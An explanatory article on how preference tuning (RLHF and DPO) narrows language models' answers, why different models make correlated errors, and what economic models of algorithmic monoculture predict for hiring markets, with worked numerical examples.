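# Preference-Tuned AI Models, Correlated Errors and Homogenized Advice

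## What preference tuning and algorithmic monoculture are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained to give answers people like. In the part of that training called preference tuning, people, or another model standing in for them, compare possible answers, and the assistant learns to produce the kind they prefer. Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants or banks assessing loans, rely on the same or very similar algorithms. If tuning narrows what each assistant says, and the assistants also resemble one another, people who consult several assistants for separate opinions may get the same opinion each time.

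In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI the request "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and 18.4% used the next most common image, a sculptor (the shares overlap because some answers offered several metaphors). The team was re-examining a result from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran much the same test on 25 models and found two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. The earlier study also found overlap in wording. When asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, models from a Chinese and an American company, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

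The river metaphor is a favorable example for anyone who thinks models are too alike, because time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither study has human answers to compare with the models' answers, and people might often choose the river too, since it is one of the oldest human images of time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

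The audience for such answers is very large. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, put ChatGPT at 1 billion weekly users by 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product, gives 1.2 billion in early November, 200 million more than two months before. Practical advice is now the most common type of request, at 28.1%, while coding help accounts for 4.6%, according to OpenAI usage data reported by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. About one message in five seeks information, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*. Americans' work requests most often concern making decisions (21.6%), as Rijo found in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). OpenAI's consumer figures cover only individual plans, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has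 expanded* (2026) explains, so they don't show how employers or banks use the same models.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Engineers train it on a large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The model produces probabilities for possible continuations, and sampling from them twice can give two different texts. A base model makes a poor assistant. Given the line "Write a metaphor about time", it may continue with a second exercise, because such lines often appear in lists of exercises in its training text.

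Training after this point is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Human writers or a stronger model supply example answers to many requests, and developers train the base model to predict those answers just as it earlier predicted ordinary text. This teaches the model to answer requests but gives it no direct information about which of two acceptable answers is better.

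That information comes from preference data. A rater sees a request with two answers and marks the better one, and developers collect many thousands of these choices. They then fit a reward model, a second network that takes in a request and an answer and puts out a score. In the usual set-up, if answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

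If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either one, and if one leads by a point, the rater has about a 73% chance of choosing it. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters split 60 to 40 in favor of response A, A's score ends up about 0.4 points higher, and the scores don't show whether the minority had different tastes or were careless.

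Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the scores to work. The assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers normally add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving away from the probabilities it started with, so that training maximizes

average score − beta × distance from the starting model

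where a larger beta holds the model closer to its start. With no penalty, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time, which is the short version of why tuning can narrow what a model says.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of data without a separate reward model. For each recorded pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Beta again controls how far the model drifts. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program scores the answers without using anyone's preferences. It checks whether the final number matches the answer key or whether the code passes its tests.

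RLHF and DPO are preference tuning because the assistant learns from verdicts that one answer is better than another, even when a judge model replaces the human raters. SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks are post-training but not preference tuning. The distinction is less clear in practice, because SFT examples reflect the tastes of whoever picks them, and examples written by an already tuned assistant also carry that assistant's preferences. Companies also combine the stages in recipes they seldom publish. Comparing a finished assistant with its base model therefore measures the effect of all post-training, and cannot by itself show that preference tuning caused a change.

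### Monoculture, polyculture and correlated errors

The word monoculture comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, note that the analogy had long been common in computer security before writers on credit and hiring adopted it. They use algorithmic monoculture to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Polyculture is the opposite, with different decision-makers relying on different algorithms.

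Real markets fall somewhere between complete monoculture and complete independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates a job market at four points along this range: all firms use the same model, firms use various models from one company, firms use the newest model from each company, and firms make unrelated choices. When an employer buys from a different vendor than its rivals, how far it escapes monoculture depends on how differently the two vendors' models behave.

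In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against relying on the farming analogy, which can mislead. A blight shrinks the harvest, whereas a shared hiring algorithm mostly changes who gets a fixed number of jobs. The analogy also misses a danger that exists without any equivalent of a blight. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, firms sharing an algorithm can make worse hires on average, even when the algorithm is better than each firm's own judgment.

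Correlated errors are mistakes that different systems make on the same cases more often than independent systems would. They would make a market with many vendors behave like a monoculture. One way to measure them is to mark each system 1 where it is wrong and 0 where it is right, then correlate the marks. Another is to count how often two systems choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues used the second method for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random.

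### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who discuss homogenized advice tend to conflate four claims: that one model repeats itself, that different models agree, that they agree when they are wrong, and that the people and institutions using them become more alike. Any of the first three can be true while the next is false.

Jiang and colleagues report repetition within a model separately from similarity between models, because only similarity between models stops a person from getting a different answer by asking a second assistant. If one assistant always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, each repeats itself, but a person who consults both still gets two ideas.

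Models can also agree without making an error, as when ten assistants all correctly say that water boils at 100 °C at sea level. Accurate models will inevitably agree often. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions must both be right on at least 80% of them, even if they were developed independently, so Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both models fail. The river metaphor is different because it has no wrong answer to share, and if people lose anything there, they lose variety.

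Models can make similar errors without passing them on to people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict public events. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the volunteers' collective forecast moved slightly toward the models' forecasts, but Spiro found no detectable influence from the models after accounting for the general movement toward the actual outcomes. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and the volunteers had little reason to defer to the models because they were far better forecasters. A less expert crowd might behave differently. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) reserve the word delegation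 for cases where people act on a model's recommendation with little checking, and they observe that most studies so far record intentions or self-reported use instead.

The fourth claim can be true without the third. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chat with an AI moved people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made them more accurate on the tasks with a correct answer. Some convergence happens because people get useful information, so a finding that users have grown alike does not show whether they are worse off.

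### What several correlated opinions are worth

When errors do coincide, the cost has a simple formula. Take N judges whose errors each have variance v and whose errors correlate, pair by pair, at r. Adding up the N errors gives N variances of v and N(N − 1) covariances of rv, so the average of the N errors has variance

v × (1 + (N − 1) r) / N

The average of n fully independent judges would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number, the count of independent judges that would do as well:

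effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this correction for survey samples in the 1960s, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated answers from language models. For example, ten judges with r = 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / r, which is about 1.47 here.

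Measured correlations vary a great deal with the task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten open-weight models pick the better of two answers, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) collected stock-market calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Applied to these panels and to Spiro's forecasters, the formula gives:

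| Panel | Judges | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, comparing answers | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Spiro, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Unanimously Bullish*, stock calls | 3 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Human annotators' errors are also correlated. On the sentence task, Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth about 5.8 independent ones, although a human majority also defined the right answers, which makes the humans look better. The practical loss is clearest when a panel is unanimous. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on roughly 0.02%.

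A low effective number does not show why errors coincide, and differences in question difficulty alone can produce one. Suppose every model answers the easy half of a test correctly and has an independent 40% chance of answering each question in the hard half correctly. Each model is then right 70% of the time. If errors were independent across the whole test, two such models would both be wrong on 9% of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 18%, and their errors correlate at 0.43, although the models have nothing in common except the test. Ten such models would be worth about two independent ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, and much of the excess correlation disappeared once questions were allowed to differ in difficulty. The paper also notes a limitation of this correction. Because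 it infers difficulty from the models' answers, questions in a blind spot shared by all the models will look hard, and the shared flaw will not appear in the results.

Kohli avoided that problem by measuring difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and this measure accounted for little of the correlation. But questions that divide people are not always hard for models, so the dispute remains unresolved. The votes are equally weak evidence under either explanation, so someone counting them can ignore the dispute. It matters a good deal to anyone trying to improve the panel, though, because replacing a model with a less similar one can remove a shared blind spot but will not make a hard question easier.

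## Why training on preferences narrows a model's answers

RLHF can narrow a model's answers even when the raters are honest, the reward model reproduces their choices exactly, and training finds the best available solution. The narrowing comes from what training maximizes, which is the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence, a measure of the tuned model's distance from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the tuned model gives, of the natural logarithm (ln) of each answer's tuned probability divided by its starting probability. Theorists often call the starting model the base model, although it has usually gone through SFT first.

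### How a small lead becomes a near certainty

Each answer contributes its reward minus beta times its logarithm. At the optimum this net value must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving a little probability from a low-value answer to a high-value one would raise the total. Solving for the tuned probability gives

tuned probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / beta)

where ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. DPO has the same optimum.

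Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. A's reward is then higher than B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.4055. With beta at 0.1, dividing this difference by beta gives 4.055, and e^4.055 is about 58. The tuned model therefore gives A about 58 times as often as B, or 98.3% of the time.

The penalty does not prevent this because it is small compared with the gain in reward. Going from an even split to A every time would raise the average reward by 0.20 and the penalty by only 0.07 (0.1 × ln 2). The model still occasionally answers B because the penalty per unit of probability removed from B grows without limit as B's share approaches zero.

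Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the two-answer case as a proposition. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its tuned probability is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/beta). They put the usual values of beta between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. In their example, an 80% majority at a beta of 0.1 gets its way 99.9999% of the time. Applying the formula to other cases, again from an even start, gives these shares for the majority's answer:

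| Raters preferring A | beta = 1 | beta = 0.5 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that a tuned model would pick one of two synonyms nearly every time even if people had no strong preference between them. In the top row, this happens only toward the low end of the usual range of beta. If raters were exactly indifferent, tuning would not change the starting shares.

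Real raters are usually less evenly divided than that. Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time. If raters split in the same proportion on every comparison, 70% agreement would mean a split of about 82 to 18. With that split and a beta of 0.1, the trained model would almost never give the minority's answer.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They show that the distortion remains even with a perfect reward model. Other researchers had blamed reward models, either because one score cannot represent many people's tastes or because the models overfit scarce data. Xiao and colleagues trace some of the distortion to the starting model, because the penalty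 for moving away from that model preserves some of its leanings. For instance, if the starting model answers B 90% of the time and 60% of raters prefer A, training with a beta (the penalty's weight) of 1 produces a model that answers A only 14% of the time.

Amplifying the majority can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that when raters disagree through carelessness, amplification filters out noise much as a majority vote does. If 60% of raters recognize the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives that answer 98.3% of the time is more accurate than its raters. However, the model would repeat a misconception just as reliably if 60% of raters shared it.

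The two-answer case also exaggerates the narrowing when there are many alternatives. Suppose raters prefer A to each of nine equally good rivals by 60 to 40. If all ten answers start out equally likely and beta is 0.1, A ends up with 86% of the probability, compared with 98% against a single rival. Against 99 such rivals it gets 37%, and the rest is spread evenly over the others. Open-ended requests allow far more than a hundred answers, but many of those answers can share features that tuning favors. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The wording varied, but the model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same relationship to the patient.

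### Raters' taste for familiar text

Majority amplification starts from a difference in what raters want. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a cause of narrowing that operates even between equally good answers. They call it typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like things they have met before, and that they tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. Since a base model learns which text is common, Zhang and colleagues use its probabilities as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

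reward = true quality + alpha × ln(starting probability)

where alpha is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the solution multiplies each starting probability by itself raised to the power alpha / beta. Among answers of equal quality, the result is

tuned probability ∝ starting probability^(1 + alpha / beta)

If alpha is 0.2 and beta is 0.1, the power is 3. Suppose three equally good answers start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Cubing these shares gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which become 78%, 17% and 5% when scaled to add up to 100%. The most common answer's share grows even though no rater thought it was higher in quality. The river metaphor for time could have become dominant this way, since it is acceptable and very familiar.

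To estimate alpha, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same request and had equal correctness scores. For each answer, they computed the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then used logistic regression to test whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. It did, with alpha estimated at 0.57 using Llama and 0.65 using GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

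The team also checked four preference datasets against five smaller or mid-sized base models, sampling 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more probable one under the base models 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 judged the answers in one of the datasets, so replacing people with a judge model does not necessarily remove the bias.

These results are much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The regression used the average log-probability per token, but the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula with a beta of 0.1 gives a power of 6.7, which would turn the 50/30/20 split into roughly 97/3/0. For answers 100 tokens long, though, an alpha of 0.57 on the average equals only 0.0057 on the total. With the same beta, the power is then 1.06 and the split becomes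 51/30/19. With a beta of 0.01, it becomes 59/27/14. Matching answers on correctness also doesn't control for other kinds of quality. Clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case some of the measured bias is a reasonable preference for clarity.

### Whether collapse is built in

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often asks for a narrow model, so better optimization or more data will not help. They compare answers two at a time, which removes the need for scaling:

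ln(tuned ratio) = ln(starting ratio) + reward difference / beta

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes e^100 times as likely as the other when beta is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting. That multiple has 44 digits, so a reward difference too small for readers to care about can eliminate an answer.

When two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of beta. This matters most for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where every correct answer usually scores 1. If a model starts out 15 times as likely to solve a problem by one correct method as by another, the ratio at the optimum is still 15, however weak the penalty is.

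Where both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, beta determines which answer is more likely. In one of their examples, the more common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when beta is 0.25 / 1.9, or about 0.13. Above that value, the common answer is more likely, but never more than about 6.7 times as likely, which was the ratio in the starting model. Below it, the rarer answer is more likely, and its advantage grows without limit as beta shrinks, so only a small beta can effectively eliminate either answer. At a beta of 0.01, the common answer's probability is close to zero.

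Korbak and colleagues had earlier argued that the KL penalty prevents collapse. Without it, they note, the optimal model puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty keeps the probability of every answer that the starting model could give above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) likewise uses a KL penalty, together with a bonus for varied output, to avoid mode collapse.

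Both sides accept the same formula, so they disagree mainly about what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and they acknowledge that some values of beta achieve this. Korbak and colleagues require only that the model keep a spread of answers shaped by its starting distribution. The stricter standard is more relevant to someone asking for advice, because the minority answer in the 80/20 example remains possible, but a user would have to ask about a million times to see it. The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is stronger than its mathematical result, which is that collapse depends on the settings. Those settings include the scale of the rewards as well as beta, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.

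In practice, training can also narrow a model more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. The optimum would have kept the model's starting ratio of 1s to 2s. Instead, in all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up producing only one number. Most runs settled on 1, which was more likely at the start, but the formula does not account for the others settling on 2.

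In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute the narrowing to how training updates a model. Each answer's update depends on its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20% and each earns 1, while wrong answers make up the other half and earn 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the updates are proportional to 0.15 and 0.10. The more common answer's lead grows although it is no better, and the larger lead makes its next update larger still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. They overstate the case in calling collapse inevitable, because with the penalty included the objective has a single optimum, which can still produce varied answers. But the feedback they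 describe can still occur if the penalty is weak or training stops before reaching the optimum.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) finds another gap between the ideal solution and the trained model. With right-or-wrong rewards, lowering beta toward zero should produce the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among the correct ones unchanged. A real network usually can't represent that distribution exactly, so training can only approximate it. In the paper's toy example, three of five answers are correct. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the ideal mix of correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time. Calculating the objective for both shows that the second model scores higher once beta falls below about 0.06. Training for a few more points of accuracy can therefore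 remove variety that the ideal solution would have kept.

These last results apply to preference tuning only to the extent that it shares an objective with training on checkable tasks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no reward to maximize. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can raise or lower a model's diversity to bring it closer to that of the training examples, and that some models start out more varied than those examples.

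### From one narrow model to many similar ones

Tuning that narrows models' answers makes the models more alike only if something pushes them in the same direction. In the example of answers A and B, two companies' models that both start at 50/50 agree half the time. If both companies' raters prefer A by 60 to 40, both models end up giving A 98.3% of the time, and they agree in 96.6% of cases. If one company's raters prefer A and the other's prefer B by the same margin, the models agree in only 3.4% of cases. Across many companies whose raters are equally likely to prefer A or B by that margin, average agreement would stay at 50%, the same as before tuning.

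Similar raters may be one reason different companies' models give the same answers. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2022 that most RLHF studies recruited crowdworkers only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. The raters need not be very similar, because tuning amplifies each group's preference, even a weak one. Suppose 55% of one company's raters prefer answer A and 70% of another's do. Models that reproduced those shares would agree 52% of the time. If both models instead start out equally likely to give either answer and are tuned at a beta of 0.1, they give A 88% and 99.98% of the time and agree 88% of the time. The same process can produce correlated errors, since a misconception held by a modest majority in each group of raters becomes every model's usual answer.

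Developers can also train on the same preferences without hiring similar raters, by using the same dataset. Slocum and colleagues tuned one of their models on UltraFeedback, the dataset with judgments from GPT-4. Developers who use it tune their models toward the same judgments. This directly makes models more similar, but it is hard to say how much of their similarity it explains, because companies seldom publish their training recipes. Even within a single project, raters are far from unanimous. Korbak and colleagues cite one in which raters and researchers agreed only 63% of the time, so it isn't safe to assume that preference tuning pushes models in the same direction on every question.

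An explanation based on typicality bias has the advantage that it doesn't depend on any particular group's opinions. In HelpSteer, the same raters' choices tracked familiarity whether it was measured with base models from an American developer or a Chinese one. But the bias pushes each model toward its own most likely answer, so models converge only if those answers coincide. Suppose one model gives three answers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them with shares of 45%, 35% and 20%. Cubing the shares and rescaling them to total 100% raises the chance that both models give the same answer from 37% to 56%. If the second model instead starts at 30%, 50% and 20%, so that the two models have different top answers, the same calculation lowers that chance from 34% to 27%.

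Common training data could explain why different models' favorite answers coincide. Companies that train on much of the same public text should get base models that rank many answers similarly, and preference tuning would then exaggerate that similarity. Zhang and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence. They counted how often the names of US states appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, and prompted Claude 4 Sonnet to name states along with their probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the model's figures came close to the frequencies in RedPajama. When prompted only to name a state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. This is one easy topic, and a model could know which states are prominent without having been trained on RedPajama. Still, the result fits the idea that public text supplies a common ranking and later training concentrates the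 answers at the top of it.

Imitation can make models alike even when their raters and base models differ. A developer who uses another assistant's answers as SFT examples trains the new model to reproduce that assistant's habits. If 98% of those answers compare time to a river, a model that learns them well becomes equally narrow without any preference tuning of its own. Imitation can also happen by accident. Slocum and colleagues note that language models now write a significant portion of online text, which other developers may collect as training data.

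These explanations can operate together, and many examples of sameness fit more than one. The iPhone slogan that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced could come from imitation, but it also resembles advertising copy that any model would have been trained on. Arbitrary habits are more useful for telling the explanations apart. If two models keep giving a fictional doctor the same unusual name, imitation or common training text is a plausible reason, but raters are unlikely to have shared a preference for that name.

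Experiments could separate the causes by changing one at a time. Tuning copies of one base model on preferences from raters in different countries would isolate the effect of the raters, and tuning different base models on the same preferences would show how much the base model matters. Comparing finished assistants cannot separate the causes, because companies use different data, raters and training methods.

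## What models of shared decision-making predict

The harm from AI models being alike depends on what people use them for. Ten employers who rely on the same ranking compete for the same applicants, but no such competition arises when ten people ask the same assistant about a headache. Most of the theory concerns hiring, where researchers can specify what each firm wants, what it knows and what happens when two firms choose the same person.

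### How a better algorithm can lower total quality

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but the firms see only noisy rankings. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate in its ranking, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate left in its own.

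The theorem has two conditions. One, a preference for the first position, is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either one must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. Equivalently, the firm hiring second must do better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's. The other, a preference for weaker competition, is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because such a rival more often leaves the best candidate available.

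Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does, even though the two hires would be better in total if both firms used their own evaluators. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's trip slower.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is worth 1 and the others 0. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first, second or third with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, independently for each firm. For the algorithm, the probabilities are 0.54, 0.28 and 0.18. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, so the probability that one of them gets the good candidate is 0.54 + 0.28, or 0.82.

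If each firm uses its own evaluator, the first firm hires the good candidate with probability 0.50. Otherwise, it hires one of the other two. The second firm then hires the good candidate if its evaluator ranked that person first (0.50) or second behind the candidate already hired (half of 0.30), a probability of 0.65. The probability that one of the firms hires the good candidate is therefore 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.65, or 0.825, slightly higher than with the shared algorithm.

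Neither firm can act on this alone. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 0.4125 | 0.3995 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.4400 | 0.4100 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each gets 0.41 instead of the 0.4125 it would get if neither did. The total is highest, at 0.8395, when only one firm uses the algorithm. The benefit therefore comes from having two independent rankings, and a different algorithm could provide the second one as well as a person could.

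The loss here is small, and a slightly better algorithm would remove it. Both firms would gain from sharing an algorithm that ranked the good candidate last less than 17.5% of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are also modest. In one, with three candidates, the total is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, sharing lowers the average value of each firm's hire from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. They can also construct cases in which sharing turns a positive total into a negative one, because a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces.

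The conditions hold in some standard models of ranking and fail in others. They always hold in the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates when the errors follow a bell curve or the Laplace distribution, which produces extreme errors more often. But with 15 candidates and Laplace errors, a firm can do better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. In the Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference by itself, so a firm should use the most accurate one available. The theorem shows that a better shared tool can do harm, but not that it usually does. Hedden and Raghavan also cite a later proof by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos that the harm is limited. If firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, they achieve at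 least half the best possible total.

### Who gains when the number of jobs is fixed

The effect can be much larger with many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market with a fixed number of jobs and more applicants than jobs. Applicants differ in which firms they like best, while all firms want the applicants with the highest true value but see only estimates of it. Under monoculture every firm sees the same estimate of an applicant, and under polyculture each firm makes its own, with independent errors. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. Monoculture changes which applicants go without a job but not how many, because the cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the jobs.

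An applicant with several separate estimates needs only the highest to clear the cutoff, whereas a shared estimate gives the applicant one chance. The cutoff therefore has to be higher with separate estimates to keep the number of hires the same.

One of the settings that Peng and Garg simulate is simple enough to solve by hand. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an estimate can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction with every error equally likely, and there are jobs for half the applicants. With a shared estimate the cutoff is 0.5, and an applicant's chance of a job equals their true value. With separate estimates and a very large number of firms, almost everyone gets at least one estimate that is nearly 0.5 too high. The cutoff therefore rises to about 1, and only people in the top half can clear it:

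| Applicant's percentile | Shared estimate: gets a job (always the first choice) | Separate estimates: gets any job | Separate estimates: gets first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 40th | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 60th | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| 80th | 80% | 100% | 30% |
| 95th | 95% | 100% | 45% |

Firms do better with separate estimates. Their average hire is at the 75th percentile, compared with the 67th when they share an estimate. The 75th is the best possible average when half the applicants get jobs. Peng and Garg prove more generally that as the number of firms grows, separate estimates come to select only the best applicants, however noisy each estimate is, while the mistakes of a shared estimate remain no matter how many firms use it. A shared algorithm can therefore be much more accurate than any one firm's judgment and still produce worse hires overall.

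When employers share an estimate of applicants, anyone who gets one offer gets them all, so everyone with a job has their first choice. Weaker applicants clearly benefit from sharing, because they get jobs only when the shared estimate overrates them, but strong applicants face a trade-off. For an applicant at the 80th percentile, sharing brings a 20% risk of having no job but raises the chance of getting their first choice from 30% to 80%.

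Separate estimates also reward people for applying widely. If everyone else applies everywhere, the applicant at the 80th percentile has a 30% chance of a job with one application, 83% with five and 97% with ten. With a shared estimate, ten applications give the same chance as one. Peng and Garg note that students who sent at least 15 applications through the Common App, an American college application service, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. When some people can submit more applications than others, separate estimates become less accurate and less fair, because a weaker applicant with many applications can displace a stronger one with few.

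The result for firms also depends on the kind of errors they make. The highest of many estimates is a good guide only if extreme overestimates are very rare. Hedden and Raghavan report that Peng and Garg later proved the opposite result for heavy-tailed errors, where extreme overestimates are common enough that every applicant has the same chance of a job, whatever their ability. The errors must also be independent, which is doubtful for firms that buy screening tools based on language models. Different companies' models tend to make correlated errors, as in the panels of Kohli and Spiro, so a market with several such vendors would get only part of the benefit of polyculture.

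### Why competitors have a reason to differ

Peng and Garg assume that firms fill all their jobs. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study a single round of hiring in which jobs can stay empty. All firms see the same score for each applicant, the probability that the applicant passes an interview. They choose at the same time whom to interview, up to a limit, and make an offer to everyone who passes. An applicant with several offers accepts one at random, so the other firms have each wasted an interview.

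In a simple example, two firms can each interview 20% of the applicants. Each applicant's score is their chance of passing an interview, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both firms interview the top 20%, and applicants who pass at one firm also pass at the other, 18% of all applicants get jobs. But each firm would do better by avoiding people its rival is interviewing. In equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its list, the two divide the top 40% between them and 32% of applicants get jobs.

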